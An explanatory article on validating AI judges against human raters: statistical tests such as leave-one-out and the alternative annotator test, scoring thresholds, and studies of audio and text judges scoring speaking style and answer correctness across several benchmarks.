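The simplest fair test is to remove each rater in turn, average the other raters' scores, and measure how well the judge and the removed rater each match that average. Including the removed rater's own scores would inflate that rater's match, because the scores would be partly compared with themselves. In the table above, including them raises the human correlation from 0.48 to 0.72, which would make a judge that is better than any single rater look worse than the raters.

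*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on scoring clinicians' communication skills. The human ratings came from five sources: the actors who played the patients and four outside raters. The judge, GPT-5.4, read only the transcripts. Its scores correlated with the human average at 0.759. The human sources' correlations ranged from 0.625 to 0.825, and the judge ranked third of the six.

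The comparison slightly favoured the judge. Hasan and colleagues compared it with the average of all five human sources, but compared each human source with the average of only the other four. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the extra source raised the judge's score by only about 0.01. When the judge and the actors were both compared with the four outside raters, the judge scored 0.719 and the actors 0.680. The team also chose this judge from ten candidate set-ups using the same ratings. The best of ten tends to look a little better than it is, though this advantage is harder to estimate. Testing the chosen judge on new conversations would remove it.

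### The alternative annotator test

Leaving one rater out produces a list of correlations but no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 answers, and works as follows:

1. Remove one rater.
2. For each answer, measure how far the judge's score and the removed rater's score are from the scores of the remaining raters. For numerical scores, the distance is the root-mean-square error.
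3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge was at least as close as the removed rater, and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of a judge.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

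Suppose three people give an answer 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. To compare the judge with the third rater, each is measured against the other two raters' scores, 3 and 4. The judge's 4 is off by 1 and 0, a root-mean-square error of 0.71. The third rater's 5 is off by 2 and 1, an error of 1.58, so the judge wins. The judge also wins against the first rater and ties with the second, who gave the same score.

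The allowance has a large effect. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge that is at least as close on 70% of answers can count as beating an expert who is at least as close on 80%, given enough answers. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may still be worse than the person.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets of text and images, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results often differed between qualities within a dataset. When the models scored photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed for colour but struggled with shape. A speech judge could easily pass for content and fail for delivery, so it makes sense to test each quality separately.

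The test works badly when raters agree only by chance. Suppose three raters choose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin, and a judge always gives a 4. On 87.5% of answers, the judge is at least as close to the other two raters' scores as the removed rater is, and the removed rater is at least as close as the judge equally often. With 100 answers and an allowance of 0.2, this judge would normally pass even though it ignores the answers. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak raters can let a judge pass, and ask researchers to always report how well their raters agreed.

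The test also works poorly if each listener hears only a few recordings, as often happens in crowdsourced ratings, because it compares the judge with each rater in turn. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need many ratings from each listener. It draws three human scores for each answer, replaces one at random with the judge's score, and measures how much Krippendorff's α falls. It repeats this many times on resampled data, and the judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement, 1 − α. About 100 answers are often enough.

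Across 20 datasets, language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on one collection of photographs because it came with known correct labels. Of the 9 set-ups at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Two of the datasets contain judgments of synthetic speech, and on these the human α was only 0.01 and 0.05. When α is that low, even a judge that scores at random can pass the test. Replacing one of three raters' scores with random numbers leaves only one of the three pairs of raters agreeing beyond chance, so α falls by about two thirds. An α of 0.6 would fall by 0.4, far more than the 0.04 the test allows, but an α of 0.05 would fall by only about 0.03, well within the 0.095 allowed. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random judges began to pass when α was below 0.1,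 and they recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2, which rules out both speech datasets. They also point out that the test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters.

### Thresholds from automated test scoring

Examination boards faced the same problem long before chatbots, when they began to mark essays and spoken answers by computer. The best-known guidelines come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Casabianca and colleagues describe them, they set three thresholds:

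| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Correlation or quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human | At least 0.70 |
| Human–human agreement minus human–machine agreement ("degradation") | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the machine's mean and the human mean, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 |

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The value 0.70 was chosen because at that level the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49).

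Using the three thresholds together helps because they detect different faults. In the eight-answer example from the previous section, Judge A has a perfect correlation but fails on the mean because it scores every answer one point too low, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Judge C passes on both correlation and the mean, even though it is off by one point on six of the eight answers.

These thresholds don't transfer well to AI models' answers. On a writing question that Casabianca and colleagues studied, two people's marks correlated at 0.82, so a perfect machine could correlate at 0.91 with one person's marks, well above the required 0.70. If two raters correlate at only 0.36, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.60 with one of them and fail, but at 0.83 with the mean of four such raters and pass. A threshold of 0.70 therefore means very little unless the paper also reports the number of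 raters and how closely they agreed.

The degradation rule adjusts to how well the raters agree, but becomes too lenient when they agree poorly. If the human–human correlation is 0.36, a judge needs a correlation of only a little over 0.26 with one rater to pass. A judge with c = 0.44 would pass, even though it captures less than a fifth of the variance in the true scores. The rule on means becomes too strict when human scores bunch together. If their standard deviation is 0.4 points, the judge's mean must differ from the human mean by less than 0.06 points, a far smaller margin than most developers need on a five-point scale.

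Casabianca and colleagues explore a measure that corrects for rater noise. The variance of the raters' noise is subtracted from the machine's mean squared error against human scores, and the measure is how much smaller the remainder is than the error from giving every answer the average score. It falls when the machine's scores have the wrong average or spread, as well as when they correlate poorly with human scores. It has no widely accepted threshold, and it can contradict the older rules. For one test question, it was only 0.25 despite a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in means.

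Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests, so they did not intend the thresholds to justify removing the human raters. They also treat agreement as only one kind of evidence. An examination board should also check whether the machine suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize to other tasks, and how they affect different groups of test takers. For a judge of spoken answers, the equivalent checks would include testing it on new spoken-language models, other languages and accents, and recordings with good words but poor delivery.

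## Do audio judges hear speaking style as people do?

Scoring delivery requires an audio judge, and Chiang and colleagues ran the most useful early test of such judges. They used speech from spoken-language models and published average scores as well as correlations, so readers can check how lenient the judges were.

### Two tests of speaking style

GPT-4o-audio, GPT-4o-mini-audio, Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni each did two tasks with 20 items. The first, described earlier, was to say a given sentence in a given style. One instruction was to use a sobbing voice that starts at moderate volume and fades until the last word is almost inaudible. Another was to sound sarcastic, drawing out one word, stressing another and pausing near the end. Recordings with the right words scored from 2 (none of the style) to 5 (all of the style).

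The second task was role-play. Each model played both sides of a conversation, such as one between a husband and a wife who has to leave for the army the next day. The researchers joined the turns with two-second silences and cut each dialogue to at most a minute. They also included recordings of human actors for comparison.

GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges, and four native English speakers rated each task. With four models and 20 items, every correlation rests on 80 scores:

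| Pearson correlation between | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4o-audio and one person | 0.355 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and one person | 0.640 | 0.319 |

Each judge's figure is the average of its correlations with the four individual raters, so neither judge benefited from being compared with a panel mean. On style instructions, Gemini did about as well as a person, and GPT-4o-audio did clearly worse. Gemini's lead of 0.04 is too small to show that it did better than a person, because a single correlation of 0.64 from 80 scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.75.

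On role-play, both judges agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues conclude that AI judges are at least as good as human evaluators for this task, but a human–human correlation of 0.253 is easy to beat when rater noise makes up most of each score. Corrected for that noise, Gemini's correlation with the true scores would be about 0.83 on style instructions and 0.63 on role-play. Gemini would therefore match about one and a half human raters on the first task and two on the second, making it less accurate than the study's panel of four.

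Changing the randomness of Gemini's output barely affected how well its scores matched people's. Across the three settings the researchers tried, the correlation on the style instructions stayed between 0.640 and 0.649.

These correlations reflect content as well as style. On the first task, any recording with the wrong words gets a 1, however well the model speaks. The role-play instructions reserve a 2 for dialogues with poor content, regardless of style. Part of a judge's correlation could come from following the words, so agreement with people doesn't show how much the judge used the sound. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* tests this.

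### How lenient the judges were

The paper doesn't report signed bias, but it does give the average score that each judge and the human raters gave each model. The biases below are calculated from those published means, by subtracting the human average from the judge's:

| Model being judged | Style: GPT-4o-audio | Style: Gemini | Role-play: GPT-4o-audio | Role-play: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
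| GPT-4o-audio | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.65 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.89 | +0.84 |
| Step-Audio | +0.41 | +0.66 | +1.59 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.73 | +0.31 | +1.22 | +0.69 |
| Average | +0.29 | +0.26 | +1.09 | +0.87 |

On style instructions, both judges scored answers about 0.3 points too high on average, but one judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.355 and the other's at 0.640. Comparing only their average bias would make the two judges look equally good.

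Both judges also agreed with people that GPT-4o-audio followed style instructions best. They agreed less with people on the other three models, which people rated close together: 2.39 for GPT-4o-mini-audio, 2.30 for Step-Audio and 2.15 for Qwen2.5-Omni. As a judge, GPT-4o-audio ranked these three in the reverse order, and Gemini also put GPT-4o-mini-audio last. The differences between the human ratings are small enough to be due to chance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that AI judges can tell a good model from a bad one but may struggle to compare several bad ones.

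On role-play, Gemini was much more lenient, but fairly evenly across the four models. Subtracting 0.87 from each of its averages brings them all within 0.2 points of the human ones. Subtracting 1.09 from GPT-4o-audio's averages still leaves Step-Audio half a point too high and GPT-4o-audio 0.44 points too low. GPT-4o-audio also ranked GPT-4o-mini-audio first, at 4.18, ahead of itself at 4.04. People put GPT-4o-audio first, but by only 0.10 points, so this swap matters less than the error on Step-Audio. People gave Step-Audio's dialogues an average of 2.28, close to "poor content" on the rubric, while GPT-4o-audio gave them 3.87, close to "somewhat natural".

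The averages show no sign that GPT-4o-audio favours its own output when it is the judge. On role-play, it scored itself less generously than any of the other three models.

A judge's individual scores can be inaccurate even when its bias is similar across models. Gemini's scores for one model's role-plays had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for the human scores. Part of the difference is probably because the human scores are averages over four raters, which narrows their spread. Still, a Gemini score corrected for bias could be far off for any one dialogue. The paper gives no mean absolute error, so we can't tell how far.

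### Human actors and realism

Both judges also rated the AI models' style closer to that of human actors than people did. People gave the recordings of actors 4.03 for style and the best model 3.39, a gap of 0.64 points. The gap was only 0.31 points for Gemini and 0.14 for GPT-4o-audio. Gemini's gap may be smaller partly because it gave the actors 4.65, which left little room on the scale for a higher score.

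The judges and raters also decided whether each dialogue was likely to be a recording of real people. This table shows the share of "yes" verdicts:

| Dialogues by | People | GPT-4o-audio | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actors | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 51% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 43% | 96% | 64% |
| Step-Audio | 25% | 73% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29% | 63% | 5% |

GPT-4o-audio could hardly distinguish GPT-4o-mini-audio from the actors. Gemini overrated the realism of the two OpenAI models by 9 and 21 percentage points and underrated that of the other two by 24 points each. Because these errors partly cancel, its average bias over the four models was only about −5 points. Gemini had overrated the two non-OpenAI models on style, so a correction that worked for their style scores would make their realism scores worse.

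Chiang and colleagues limit their claim to speaking style in English and point out that Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni may do better in Chinese. The speakers in their role-plays also took strict turns, so the study doesn't cover interruptions or overlapping speech.

### Newer judges and more languages

The main evidence from other languages comes from text-to-speech systems, which read out a given text instead of composing a reply. *MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these systems follow instructions about qualities such as age, pitch, speed, emotion and accent in ten languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged whether each recording was a poor, partial or strong match to the instruction. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 30 native speakers each for English and Chinese and 10 for each of the other languages. They used only recordings that had passed an automatic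 check of the words, so the judge couldn't gain much by spotting wrong words, as a judge could on Chiang and colleagues' first task.

Across ten languages, people's rank correlations with one another ranged from 0.69 in Chinese to 0.79 in Japanese. The judge's correlations with people were slightly lower in every language, ranging from 0.67 in Chinese to 0.77 in Japanese. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the judge as a stand-in for people at scale, though not for replacing them entirely.

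*MINT-Bench* compared the judge with the average of all the raters but compared people with one another, so the real gap is larger than it looks. In English, the judge scored 0.75 against the average, and people scored 0.77 against each other. The formulas for rater noise imply that the judge would score about 0.66 against a single person. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.09 to 0.13 in every language. These formulas are designed for Pearson correlations and are only a rough guide for ranks, but they suggest that the judge was less accurate than a single native speaker. Relative to people, it did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on style instructions, although it is a newer model. People agreed with each other more closely in *MINT-Bench*, which made them harder to match.

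Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), at a company that sells synthetic voices, reported a smaller check in *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*. They placed tags such as "laugh", "inhale" and "whispers" at exact points in a text and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether a system had followed them. A professional team rated 200 of the clips with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge and the team agreed on 76.2% of decisions about whether a tagged sound was present. The reported kappa of 0.47 implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement.

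On the 1–5 scales, the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.55 for naturalness and 0.42 for expressiveness, accounting for 30% and 18% of the variance in the human scores. The report doesn't say how well the human raters agreed, so some of the remaining variance may be rater noise.

One of the report's figures for expressiveness also looks wrong. It gives a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.47 and a Pearson correlation of 0.42, but this kappa can't be higher than a positive Pearson correlation on the same scores. Either there is a misprint or the team calculated the two figures from different versions of the scores. Liao and colleagues recommend the judge for preliminary screening and relative comparisons, and acknowledge a gap in exact scoring.

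### When neither recording is better

Comparing two recordings should be easier than scoring each one exactly, but it introduces a new kind of error. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,175 pairs of recordings of human speakers. For each pair, a judge had to either declare a tie or pick the recording that better matched a description, such as whispering, stressing a certain word or sounding elderly. A tie was the right answer for nearly half the pairs, because both recordings fitted the description or neither did.

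Six people judged 250 of the pairs and were right 79.2% of the time. The five AI judges averaged 47%, about 32 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of them at 61.5%, and GPT-4o Audio managed 46.4%. Ties account for most of Gemini's shortfall, as this table of correct answers shows:

| Description | People, clear winner | Gemini, clear winner | People, tie | Gemini, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
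| Style | 86.0% | 79.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| Emphasis | 95.3% | 82.3% | 76.0% | 19.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 77.5% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 84.9% | 75.3% | 43.4% |

When there was a clear winner, Gemini averaged 81% over these four descriptions and people averaged 83%. On ties, Gemini averaged 29% and people 69%. For style and emphasis, Gemini did worse on ties than random choice among the three options, which would have got a third right. GPT-4o Audio recognised only 3.8% of the style ties. The fifth description, speaking rate, had no ties, and Gemini scored 88.9% on it, close to people's 91.0%.

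When comparing two versions of a voice model, a judge that almost never declares a tie will pick a winner even if the versions sound equally good. Running every comparison in both orders, as *DRAMA-Eval* did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps only a little, because it doesn't remove a preference that the judge repeats in both orders.

Jeon and colleagues also varied whether the two recordings contained the same words. Gemini judged style correctly for 83.8% of pairs with the same words but only 36.6% of pairs with different words, while people were right about 86% of the time on both. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on the text when they judge style.

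Ties may explain much of this drop instead. Half of all the style pairs were ties, but the share must have been lower among same-word pairs. SpeechJudge-7B, a model trained to judge how natural speech sounds, recognised only 1.7% of style ties, so it could not have got 65.6% of the same-word pairs right, as it did, if half of them had been ties. If no same-word pairs were ties, the published averages imply that Gemini was right on about 74% of the different-word pairs that had a clear winner. Among pairs with a clear winner, its accuracy would then have dropped by about 10 points when the words differed, rather than 47.

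### Recording quality is easier to judge than delivery

The evidence so far comes from general-purpose models not trained for the particular rating task. The two models in *Qwen-Audio-Jev*, however, were specially trained to return scores and decisions about audio, and their results differ sharply between sound quality and delivery. The larger model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.82 for the overall quality of call recordings and 0.87 for synthetic voices. For English learners' pronunciation accuracy, fluency and prosody, the correlations were only between 0.32 and 0.41.

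Part of this difference may come from the narrow range of the learners' human scores, which are mostly high. The smaller model's results fit this explanation. Its mean absolute error was about 10% of the scale for fluency and 11% for call quality, but its correlation was only 0.43 for fluency, compared with 0.81 for call quality. The explanation doesn't account for the larger model's results, because its errors were also bigger on the learners' speech, at 16% of the scale for fluency and 11% for call quality.

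The learners' recordings are the same collection that Parikh and colleagues used in their January 2026 test of Qwen2-Audio, an older model with no special training for the task. The speakers were 250 people, both children and adults, so the study tests whether a model can score human speech and says little directly about synthetic voices. The table sets its results beside those of the newer models:

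| Quality | Qwen2-Audio, within 1 point of 10 | Qwen2-Audio, r | Larger Qwen-Audio-Jev, r | Smaller Qwen-Audio-Jev, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation accuracy | 68.1% | 0.206 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 69.0% | 0.053 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Prosody | 67.3% | 0.140 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Completeness | 37.8% | −0.021 | not tested | not tested |

Qwen2-Audio had respectable pass rates but low correlations for accuracy and prosody, as it did for fluency. The published paper lists these correlations as 0.140 for accuracy and 0.206 for prosody in its text but swaps the two values in its table. The table is probably right, because the text also describes accuracy as having the highest correlation.

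Parikh and colleagues report much higher correlations, up to 0.671, after counting near misses as matches. These correlations seem to measure whether the model's score was more likely to be within 2 points of the human score when the human score was high. A judge that gave every speaker an 8 would do well on such a measure, because its scores would be close to the human scores only for good speakers.

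Qwen2-Audio's poor results may reflect the weaknesses of that model more than those of audio judges in general. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), Qwen2-Audio named the speaker's tone correctly only 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among the seven options. The newer Qwen2.5-Omni was correct 53.7% of the time.

More recent judges still have trouble with delivery. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) built 860 test items from synthetic speech, many with a deliberate fault, and had three linguists check them for ten kinds of error. In one item, the voice announces the death of a beloved dog in a euphoric tone. The four audio judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, were better at catching errors in single words, such as a wrong sound or stress on the wrong syllable, than errors in how a sentence was spoken. Their success depended on the prompt, and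 none reliably detected the full range of faults.

The linguists agreed with each other less about some kinds of delivery. Krippendorff's α was 0.82 for stress within a word but only 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness, so whether a judge is mistaken on those two is partly a matter of opinion. Differences of opinion don't excuse a judge's mistakes on speaking rate or the placement of pauses, where α was above 0.7.

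## Do AI judges agree with people on whether the answer is correct?

Correctness is easier to judge than delivery because someone can write down in advance what counts as right, whereas listeners can reasonably disagree about whether a voice was expressive enough. For a factual question such as "What is the state fruit of Telangana?", the standard is usually a reference answer ("mango") that the judge compares with the model's answer. For a longer reply, it can be a checklist of yes-or-no requirements.

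A strong AI judge can agree closely with people when it sees only a reference answer and the answer to be scored. When Sedláček and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only these two, without the question, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human means, compared with 0.84 when it also had the question and some background. Weaker judges depended more on the question and background. Without them, the correlation for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, dropped from 0.82 to 0.54.

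In all the studies in this section, the judge read the answers as text and never heard them. The models being judged mostly answered in writing, even when the questions were spoken or were about a recording. The results therefore show how well a judge can check the words of an answer when given the text.

### Telugu quiz questions

*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges in Telugu, a major language of southern India. The test used written versions of 100 of the benchmark's 2,001 spoken quiz questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 3 each answered all 100 in writing. Five native speakers, including some of the paper's authors, scored all 400 answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). The same four models then acted as judges. Each judge read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and used the same rubric as the raters.

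| Judge | Rank correlation (ρ) | MAE | Signed bias | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.86 | 0.46 | −0.28 | −1.28 to 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.07 | −1.57 to 1.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.62 | +0.34 | −1.15 to 1.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.87 | +0.31 | −2.31 to 2.93 |

Gemma 3 27B was a less accurate judge than Gemini, but it had almost no bias. Its errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low, with a standard deviation of about 0.77 points, compared with 0.51 for Gemini. About 80% of Gemini's total error came from scoring too low, so adding a constant to its scores would remove some of that error.

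If the bias were the same for all answers, Gemini would normally give a 3 or a 4 to an answer that people scored 4, while Gemma 3 27B could give it a 3, 4 or 5.

Older automatic methods did much worse. Exact match, which checks whether the answer is identical to the reference, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the human scores. One question asked which regions of India cyclones often hit. The reference answer was "the East coastal regions", and Gemini named four states on that coast. Its answer was correct and more detailed, but exact match gave it a zero. The paper also lists a bias of −2.47 points for exact match, which is probably meaningless because exact match gives 0 or 1 while the human scores run from 1 to 5. The mean absolute error is also 2.47, so exact match never scored an answer higher than the humans did, as expected with those scales.

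The results probably make the AI judges look somewhat better than they are. Akkiraju and colleagues repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to raise its correlation with the human ratings, and they don't describe testing the final prompt on a separate set of answers. They report close agreement among the raters, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.836, but this excludes the 20 answers people disagreed about most, each with scores ranging from 1 to 5. α for all 400 answers would be lower. Gemini also wrote a quarter of the answers it judged. The paper doesn't report Gemini's bias on those answers separately, so the average could hide a tendency to score its own answers higher.

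### Lenient on poor answers, strict on good ones

Gemini tended to score poor answers too high and good answers too low, which makes weak and strong models look more alike than they are. Akkiraju and colleagues warn that this limits fine-grained comparisons.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the judge can only err upward when all the raters give an answer a 1, and only downward when they all give it a 5. The team also plotted the judge's errors against the human score alone, which Bland and Altman advise against. That probably mattered little here, because the average of five raters who agree this closely contains little noise.

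*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that listen to audio and answer in writing, shows the same pattern in more detail. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with reference texts and scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored a sample of 197 answers, with one person per answer. The paper includes a table of how often each judge score occurred with each human score, from which you can calculate the bias at each level:

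| Human score | Number of answers | Judge's average score | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1.38 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 27 | 2.44 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 24 | 3.13 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 41 | 3.17 | −0.83 |
| 5 | 58 | 4.21 | −0.79 |

The overall bias is −0.24, but the bias differs between good and bad answers. GPT-4o scored answers that people gave a 4 about the same as answers that people gave a 3. The ends of the scale can't explain this, because GPT-4o could have given the higher-rated answers a 5.

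Rater noise is a bigger problem here than in the Telugu study, because each human score comes from one person. Some of the 4s and 5s were probably too generous, so even a perfect judge would have scored those answers lower. Grouping the answers by the average of the judge's score and the human score, as Bland and Altman recommend, weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. The bias is then +0.15 for averages of 2 or less, −0.31 for those between 2 and 4, and −0.53 for averages of 4 or more.

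A bias measured on one mix of answers may also not hold for another. On the 400 Telugu answers, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.62 points higher than Gemini on average. But when Akkiraju and colleagues had both models judge 2,001 answers that Gemini had written, Gemma gave the lower score on 46% of them and the higher score on only 21%. Gemini's answers were the best in the study, and Gemma sometimes gave low scores to correct answers written in a different form. When the reference was "March twenty-three" and the answer was "March 23", Gemini gave it a 5 and Gemma gave it a 1. Gemini may also have scored its own answers too high. Either way, correcting Gemma's scores for the bias found in the mixed sample would have made many of these errors worse.

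### The wrong kappa in *AHELM*

*AHELM* reports that GPT-4o matched the human score exactly on 50.8% of answers and came within 1 point on 83.8%. Both figures match the table of counts. GPT-4o clearly did better than a constant score of 4, which would have come within 1 point on 62%.

The paper also reports a weighted kappa of 83.3% in the main text and 83.8% in the appendix. The formula for Cohen's kappa (κ) without weights is:

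κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Weighted versions of κ give partial credit for near misses. κ calculated from the table is 0.39 without weights, 0.59 if the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the disagreement, and 0.74 if it grows with its square. None is close to 0.838, which is exactly the share of answers whose scores are within 1 point of each other, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

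The mistake could affect the choice of judge. *AHELM* prefers GPT-4o because its reported κ was the highest of five models, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 76.8%. If the other figures are correct and use squared penalties, Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-4o. The study also had only one rater per answer, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed. That makes it hard to tell whether 50.8% exact agreement is good.

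### Small errors and complete reversals

Sedláček and colleagues gave their AI judges a short explanation of why the reference answer was right, but not the recording that the question was about. Gemini had generated these explanations from the audio. The human raters read the same explanations, but they could play the recording if the text wasn't enough. The team chose text judges partly to avoid having audio models judge other audio models.

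The ORCA researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with ORCA, a set of small models they had trained on human ratings, using 1,240 answers from a benchmark kept out of the training data. One ORCA model, with 3 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the mean human ratings and a mean absolute error of 7.8%. Gemini's correlation was 0.84 and its error was 8.9%. If these percentages refer to the 4 points between the lowest and highest score, the errors are about 0.31 and 0.36 points.

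Gemini's average error was therefore smaller than in the Telugu study, where it was 0.46. But its errors were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.72 points, which puts the limits of agreement about 1.4 points on either side of the average error, compared with 1 point in the Telugu study. This is probably because most of Gemini's scores were very close to the human ones, but on a few answers it reversed the human verdict, giving a low score to a correct answer or a high score to a wrong one. These few reversals may matter more than the average error to a user who relies on single scores.

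The comparison put Gemini at a slight disadvantage because the raters could take off up to a point for a correct but wordy answer, while Gemini's instructions didn't mention length. ORCA could learn this penalty from the human ratings it was trained on.

Reference answers can also be wrong or ambiguous. The team reviewed 2,000 questions from two other benchmarks and corrected 73 reference answers and 402 questions. A judge that follows a wrong reference will mark correct answers as wrong every time. For the final test, the team started with 384 questions and removed those that raters had flagged or that every rater had skipped, which left 248. The results therefore apply to questions that people found clear, and the judge would probably do worse on the original benchmark.

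Raters could disagree even on clear questions. One question was which geometrical instrument a recording contained. The reference answer was "scale", which is another word for a ruler, and the model answered "ruler". Three people scored this answer 1, 3 and 5.

### Checklists with pass/fail items

With a checklist, the judge checks a reply against small requirements instead of deciding how many points a partly correct answer deserves. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) contains 452 recorded conversations between people and AI models, with 1,712 checklist items for the final replies. An item might require a reply to avoid mentioning leather products because the user ruled them out earlier. The users spoke, and some of the models could too, but the judge read only the text of each reply.

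People and six language models graded replies from GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all the items. The models' agreement with people ranged from a κ of 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which Gosai and colleagues chose as their judge. Picking the best of six on the same data slightly inflates its score, but all six agreed well with people.

The judge agreed with people on about 93% of items, but its agreement on whole replies may be lower, because a reply passes only if it meets every item on its list, and the average list has almost four. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would make at least one on about 24% of replies. Some of these mistakes wouldn't change the result, because a reply that fails two items still fails if the judge wrongly passes one of them.

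Some requirements are harder to agree on. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in conversations among several people. In one scene, a mother tells the assistant not to reveal what she bought for her husband's birthday or what it cost, and he then asks the assistant directly. The assistant has to keep the secret without pretending to know nothing about the gift. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read a transcript of the conversation and the assistant's written output.

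Xiong and colleagues checked the judge against 869 pass/fail decisions that eleven paid online workers made about 216 responses. The judge agreed with the workers 82.6% of the time (κ = 0.63). Two workers who graded the same item agreed 79.3% of the time (κ = 0.56). Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from an additional rater. The comparison is fair in one respect, because it measures the judge against one person at a time rather than a panel average.

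However, the workers saw what the paper calls "the judge's textual evidence" before they decided. If this means the judge's reasons for its verdict, those reasons may have persuaded some workers to agree with it. If it means only the text the judge had read, the judge's reasons couldn't have influenced them, but the workers, like the judge, were grading a transcript. A new check with workers who don't see the judge's reasons would show whether those reasons inflated the agreement.

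### Choosing the better answer in eight languages

Agreement was much lower when the judge picked the better of two answers than when it checked one answer against a fixed standard. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models that gave text answers to spoken questions in 23 languages. The judge, a multilingual language model called Command A, compared each answer with one from a baseline that transcribed the question and passed it to a text model.

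Three native speakers then judged the same pairs in eight of the languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 75.6% of pairs when the baseline was compared with Qwen2.5-Omni and on 52.4% when it was compared with GPT-Audio. κ was only about 0.19 in both cases.

Ogunremi and colleagues attribute the low κ to one system winning nearly every time. This raises the agreement expected by chance, which lowers κ just as it lowers Krippendorff's α. Solving the formula for κ shows that chance agreement was about 70% in the Qwen2.5-Omni comparison, which supports this explanation. For GPT-Audio it was only about 42%, so the judge could have done much better than chance but did little better. They also say that the answers in the GPT-Audio comparison were similar in quality and that the raters often disagreed. This is a better explanation, but it contradicts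 the first one.

People may prefer one of two correct answers because it is clearer or more polite, so this result doesn't show that judges can't assess correctness in these languages. The Telugu study found good agreement outside English when the judge had a reference answer, but it used a different judge, so comparing the two studies doesn't separate the effects of language and task.

### Errors that a text judge cannot see

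A voice assistant can generate the text "Your flight leaves at 6:15" but say "six fifty" aloud. A judge that reads the text will mark the answer correct, but a traveller who relies on the voice will miss her flight. The voice can also mispronounce a correctly spelled doctor's name so badly that a patient asks for the wrong person. These are errors of content as well as delivery, because the listener receives the wrong information. None of the studies in this section measured how often such errors happen.

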